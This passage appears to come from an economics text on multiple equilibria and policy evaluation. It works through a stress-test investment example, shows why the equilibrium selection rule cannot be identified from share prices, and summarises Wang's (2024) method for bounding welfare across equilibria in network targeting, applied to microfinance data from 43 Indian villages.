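The investment game shows why the two questions are separate. Suppose the prior is 0.6, and a regulator publishes a test that raises the belief to 0.75 with probability 0.8 and otherwise lowers it to 0. Each firm's shares are worth its expected payoff. After good news, joint investment is the only equilibrium and each firm is worth 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. After bad news, both firms stay out and are worth 0. Just before the result, when investors know a test is coming, each firm is therefore worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

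| | Best-equilibrium rule | Worst-equilibrium rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value just before the result | 1 | 1 |
| Value after good news | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Value after bad news | 0 | 0 |
| Value if there had been no test | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average gain from the test | 0.2 | 1 |

Under both rules, share prices rise by 25 percent after good news and fall to zero after bad news. A researcher who observed every price movement therefore could not tell whether the test was worth 0.2 or 1 per firm. That requires knowing the value without a test, and the price just before the result is not that value, because investors already expect a result.

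Tested banks usually differ from untested ones, which limits what a comparison between them can show. The 2009 US stress test covered only the largest banks, and the government offered capital to those that could not raise enough themselves. A calm market after the results could reflect news about the banks, new confidence that other investors would stay, or the promise of public money.

### Bounding a policy's effect over all equilibria

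If the data cannot identify the selection rule, a researcher can estimate the players' payoffs and calculate a policy's results in every equilibrium. Wang (2024) develops this approach in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, where a planner chooses which members of a social network to treat, for example by giving them information about a loan programme. Each member then decides whether to take part, and taking part becomes more attractive as more of their neighbours do.

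The method first uses past choices to estimate how much people care about their own circumstances, the treatment and their neighbours' expected decisions. For any new allocation of treatments, these estimates give a range of possible welfare, from the least favourable equilibrium to the most favourable. Wang derives a formula for the ends of this range, so the researcher need not list every equilibrium, which would be impractical in a large network. An algorithm then assigns treatments one at a time, each to the person whose treatment most raises welfare in the least favourable equilibrium.

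Wang applies the method to data on microfinance in 43 Indian villages and finds that participation reinforces itself in this way in 16 of them. In those 16 villages, estimated welfare under the new allocation is 20 to 270 percent higher than under the lender's allocation, and 116 percent higher on average. The lower end of the welfare range under the new allocation is above the upper end under both the lender's allocation and random allocation, so the new allocation is better whichever equilibrium each village plays, provided the estimated model is right. These are model predictions, and nobody has tried the new allocation in the villages.

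The same reasoning can rank policies in the stress-test example, even though one cannot infer the selection rule from share prices. Each firm's expected payoff is 1 in every equilibrium with the test, and between 0 and 0.8 without it. A regulator who cares about the firms' payoffs should therefore run the test under any selection rule, although the test could raise each firm's expected payoff by as little as 0.2 or as much as 1.

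The ranges often overlap, as they do for silence and the favourable report in the investment game at even odds. To tell which policy is better, the designer would then need evidence about how these particular firms behave when both equilibria are possible, because better estimates of their payoffs would not answer the question.
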